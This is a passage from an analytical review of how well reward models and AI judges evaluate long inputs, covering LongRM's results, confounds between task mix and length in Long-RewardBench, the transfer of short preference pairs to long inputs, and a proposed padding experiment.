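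Qwen3-8B gained 20 points on pairs, rising from 41% to 61%. Random verdicts in the correct format would score 50%, so learning the format could account for 9 of those points. The other 11 suggest some skill at choosing the better answer. Qwen3-8B also lost 3.4 points on RewardBench, mostly on difficult chat prompts and reasoning. The team suspects that this model is sensitive to a change in the type of training data.

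Scalar reward models always return a number, so they can't fail on format, which probably helps explain why they gained only two or three points overall. The team instead attributes the small gain to their high starting scores and the modest amount of long training data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the gain came entirely from the rankings. Its accuracy on question answering rose from 64.6% to 74.2%, but its accuracy on summaries fell from 80.5% to 73.5%, and the losses cancelled out the gains. The paper's claim of improvement across all tasks doesn't fit these figures.

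Skywork-Reward-V2 also provides the paper's best evidence that preferences learned on short inputs carry over to long ones. It presumably learned mostly from ordinary short prompts, yet it was right on 72% of pairs before any of LongRM's long-input training. The four generative models were right on only 59% to 63% after training. The 72% doesn't establish that the model reads the documents, because the rejected answer often comes from a damaged input, and a reward model might recognise many such answers as bad without the source. The removal test would measure how many bad answers it can recognise this way.

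The team also tested whether LongRM's judgements are useful for training. A language model generated two answers to each of 4,000 prompts from LongMIT, a reward model picked one answer per prompt, and the team trained the language model on the chosen answers. The table gives average scores on LongBench-E, a benchmark of long-input tasks.

| Language model | Before | Answers chosen by a short-input reward model | Answers chosen by LongRM |
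|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.97 | 34.56 | 35.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.81 | 37.54 | 38.01 |

LongRM did better in both cases, but its lead for Qwen3-8B was under half a point. The team's conclusion that short-input reward models fail to provide effective supervision is too strong for differences this small. On summarisation, the two reward models led to almost the same scores (9.27 and 9.26 for Llama, 8.47 and 8.57 for Qwen3). The experiment also needs a control that picks answers at random, because training a model on its own answers could change its scores regardless of which answers are picked.

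### Why a judge might do better at 128,000 tokens

Several judges were more accurate on long inputs than on short ones, the opposite of what we would expect if length itself made judging harder. After LongRM's training, Qwen3-8B was right on 51.8% of pairs in the 8K group and 87.0% in the 128K group. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 49.0% to 80.9%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 57.1% to 80.8%. Longer inputs are unlikely to make judging easier for several unrelated models, so the pairs in the two groups probably differ in some way other than length.

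The groups differ in material as well as length. The next table gives each task's share of the samples at each length, calculated from the benchmark's distribution of all 1,900 samples.

| | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 13% | 18% | 34% | 58% | 46% |
| Summarisation | 36% | 24% | 18% | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Citation | 7% | 30% | 44% | 36% | 9% | 0% |
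| Code | 6% | 17% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 23% |
| Safety | 24% | 4% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics and learning from examples | 16% | 11% | 10% | 13% | 6% | 11% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, accuracy on pairs | 60.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 53.3% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

Citation, on which the trained Qwen3-8B is barely better than chance, makes up almost a third of the 8K group and none of the 128K group. This looks like the explanation, but it isn't enough. If a_t is the model's average accuracy on task t, and w_t is that task's share of a length group, then the task mix alone predicts an accuracy of

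w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₇a₇

For the trained Qwen3-8B, this comes to about 59% in both groups. The prediction is approximate because the mix includes rankings as well as pairs, but it falls far short of a 35-point difference. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference either. The published percentages imply about 115 pairs in the 128K group, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points.

The cause must therefore lie partly in differences within the tasks. Of the 62 code samples in the 128K group, 56 are about running code, a type absent from the 8K group. Almost all question answering at 128K is about single documents, while more than half of it at 8K is synthetic puzzles.

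The team also built the pairs differently at different lengths. It reports that the 500 pairs in which one model wrote both answers are spread evenly from 16K to 128K. That can't be true for every task, because 119 of the 140 safety pairs are in the 4K and 8K groups. If it is roughly right, most pairs in the longer groups compare a model's answer with its answer to a damaged input, while most pairs in the shorter groups compare answers from two different models. Some damaged inputs will lead a model to say that the document doesn't mention the subject, and a judge can reject such answers at any length.

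Long-RewardBench is still useful for comparing judges at a given length, but a change in a judge's score from one length to the next doesn't measure the effect of length.

### Newer judges

*To Jev or Not to Jev* also gives the accuracy of newer judges by length. Several are decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single pass without writing any text, so they can't give a badly formatted verdict. The table covers the 216 pairs that fit within 65,536 tokens.

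| Judge, accuracy on pairs (%) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

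GPT-5.6 stays around 80% with no clear decline as inputs get longer, so the collapse that *LongRM* reported in 2025 is not inevitable for AI judges. The scores in the 64K column are almost uninformative because a single pair changes a score by 11 points.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs partly separates the effect of length from the effect of task. Kev-4B was 5 points behind GPT-5.6 in the 4K group and about 24 points behind on all the longer pairs combined. The gap widened by slightly more than sampling error would explain. Differences in pair difficulty can't explain this unless they affected the two judges differently, and formatting can't explain it either. Kev-4B therefore seems to lose accuracy on longer inputs.

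Accuracy on short inputs is a poor predictor of which judge will do best on long ones. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with checkable answers, Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4%. On the long pairs, Opus scored about nine points lower than GPT-5.6. Some of the labels Opus disagreed with may be wrong, but both judges were scored against the same labels.

*General Decision Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of length by testing models on two multiple-choice benchmarks at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three models, which included both decision models and ordinary language models, became less accurate as the context grew. They did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the input, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. Choosing the right option for a question resembles choosing the better of two answers, so this is fairly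 direct evidence that added text makes judging harder. The benchmarks don't test judgements of completeness, for which no single sentence contains the evidence.

*MemoryRewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge how well language models manage their memory over long tasks. Most scored above 50% up to 64,000 tokens. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers to check consistency, only two models stayed above 50% at most lengths, and the others became markedly inconsistent beyond 32,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B's performance collapsed at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, much as it had in LongRM's test.

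In some applications, much of the benefit of a longer window is that the reward model can score long inputs at all. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a reward model to assess the work of coding agents, whose logs can be very long. Widening its window from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens improved performance substantially, partly because the model could now score attempts that had been too long for it to read.

### Why short pairs can help a policy model

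The evidence that preferences learned on short inputs carry over to long ones comes from training language models to write answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO with only short preference pairs did not harm performance on long inputs, as long as the model already handled them well after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on short data alone did harm it. The finished models did well on long-input tests, and the 405-billion-parameter version scored 83.4% on multiple-choice questions about novels.

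In *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models that accept up to a million tokens, using a method similar to DPO on pairs of at most 8,192 tokens. They compared the models before and after this training on LongBench-Chat, which scores open-ended answers about long documents out of 10.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
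| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

All three improved, so something the models learned from short pairs carried over to long inputs. Yang and colleagues don't compare this with training on long pairs, which might have helped more. Sun and colleagues also note that training on short texts helps models handle longer ones, but they find that their method, which penalizes changing scores, does better.

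The Qwen models had already learned to read long inputs by the time they saw these short preference pairs, so they only had to learn from the pairs how to answer. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-input tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 37.6 at 128,000 tokens after pre-training on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. It scored 83.8 after pre-training on texts four times as long, while its scores at 4,000 tokens hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning then added examples of up to 262,144 tokens.

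That is why the result may not apply to reward models. Suppose the quality of an answer has two parts, its manner M (such as clarity and organisation) and its use of the evidence E. The difference between two answers is

Q(y₁) − Q(y₂) = [M(y₁) − M(y₂)] + [E(y₁) − E(y₂)]

If short pairs teach a policy model to write more clearly, M rises for all its answers, including those about long documents, and its average score rises too. But the answers a reward model compares usually come from one policy and are written in a similar manner, so the first bracket is close to zero and the second determines which answer scores higher. In the contract example, both answers may be equally clear even though one gives the old notice period, so a reward model that learned only to value clarity cannot choose between them.

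The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning used only short instructions because training on long ones is expensive and too few reward models give suitable signals for long tasks. It also reports that this short training improved the policy on long inputs. The Qwen developers therefore seem to have recognized that a policy can improve on long inputs even when existing reward models are unsuitable for judging them.

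A reward model inherits its base model's ability to process text. If the base model can find the amendment, short pairs may be enough to teach the reward model what to do with it. This would be consistent with Selene-Mini's steady accuracy and perhaps Skywork-Reward-V2's 72%. A developer who wants preferences learned on short inputs to carry over to long ones should therefore start from a base model that already handles long inputs well, rather than one whose context window needs extending.

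### An experiment to isolate length

Padding the same pairs to several lengths, as with the bridge summaries, would separate the effect of length from the effect of the task. The experiment could begin with about 500 pairs whose sources are under 2,000 tokens. Three people would judge each pair, and the researchers would keep only the pairs on which all three agreed. At ten minutes a judgement, this would take 250 hours, plus time to replace the discarded pairs.

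The researchers would then pad each source to 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens with other documents from the same field. To make sure the padding doesn't change which answer is better, a program could find every added passage that shares a name, date or figure with either answer, and people would check only those passages. The prompt would name the source document, so that a summary of one article isn't judged as an incomplete summary of all of them. The source should appear at the start, middle and end of the input equally often, because *General Decision Models* found a weakness in the middle.

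Reusing the same pairs also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that padding turns b correct verdicts into wrong ones and c wrong verdicts into correct ones. With n pairs,

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If the same 500 pairs are judged at both lengths, and 50 verdicts change from right to wrong while 25 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points with a margin of error of about 3.4. With a different set of 500 pairs at each length, the margin would be about 5 points, so the same fall could be due to chance. The researchers should also report the share of usable verdicts separately, so that readers don't mistake a formatting problem for a failure of judgement.

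This would measure the effect of length on one reward model. Running it on two models that differ only in whether their training inputs were padded would show how much of the effect comes from training on short inputs. Suppose the model trained on short inputs falls from 82% to 70% between the shortest and longest versions, and the one trained on padded inputs falls from 81% to 77%. Then 8 of the 12 points lost come from the length of the training inputs. The other 4 are lost even with padded training, and may reflect the limits of the base model.

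A pilot would need no training and almost no new labelling. People have already judged 300 OpenGenAlign pairs, and the existing reward model could score both answers in each pair at all four lengths, for 2,400 scores in total. If padding changed which answer the model preferred in 15% of pairs, the margin of error on the change in accuracy would be a little over 4 points, small enough to detect a drop close in size to those *LongRM* reported.
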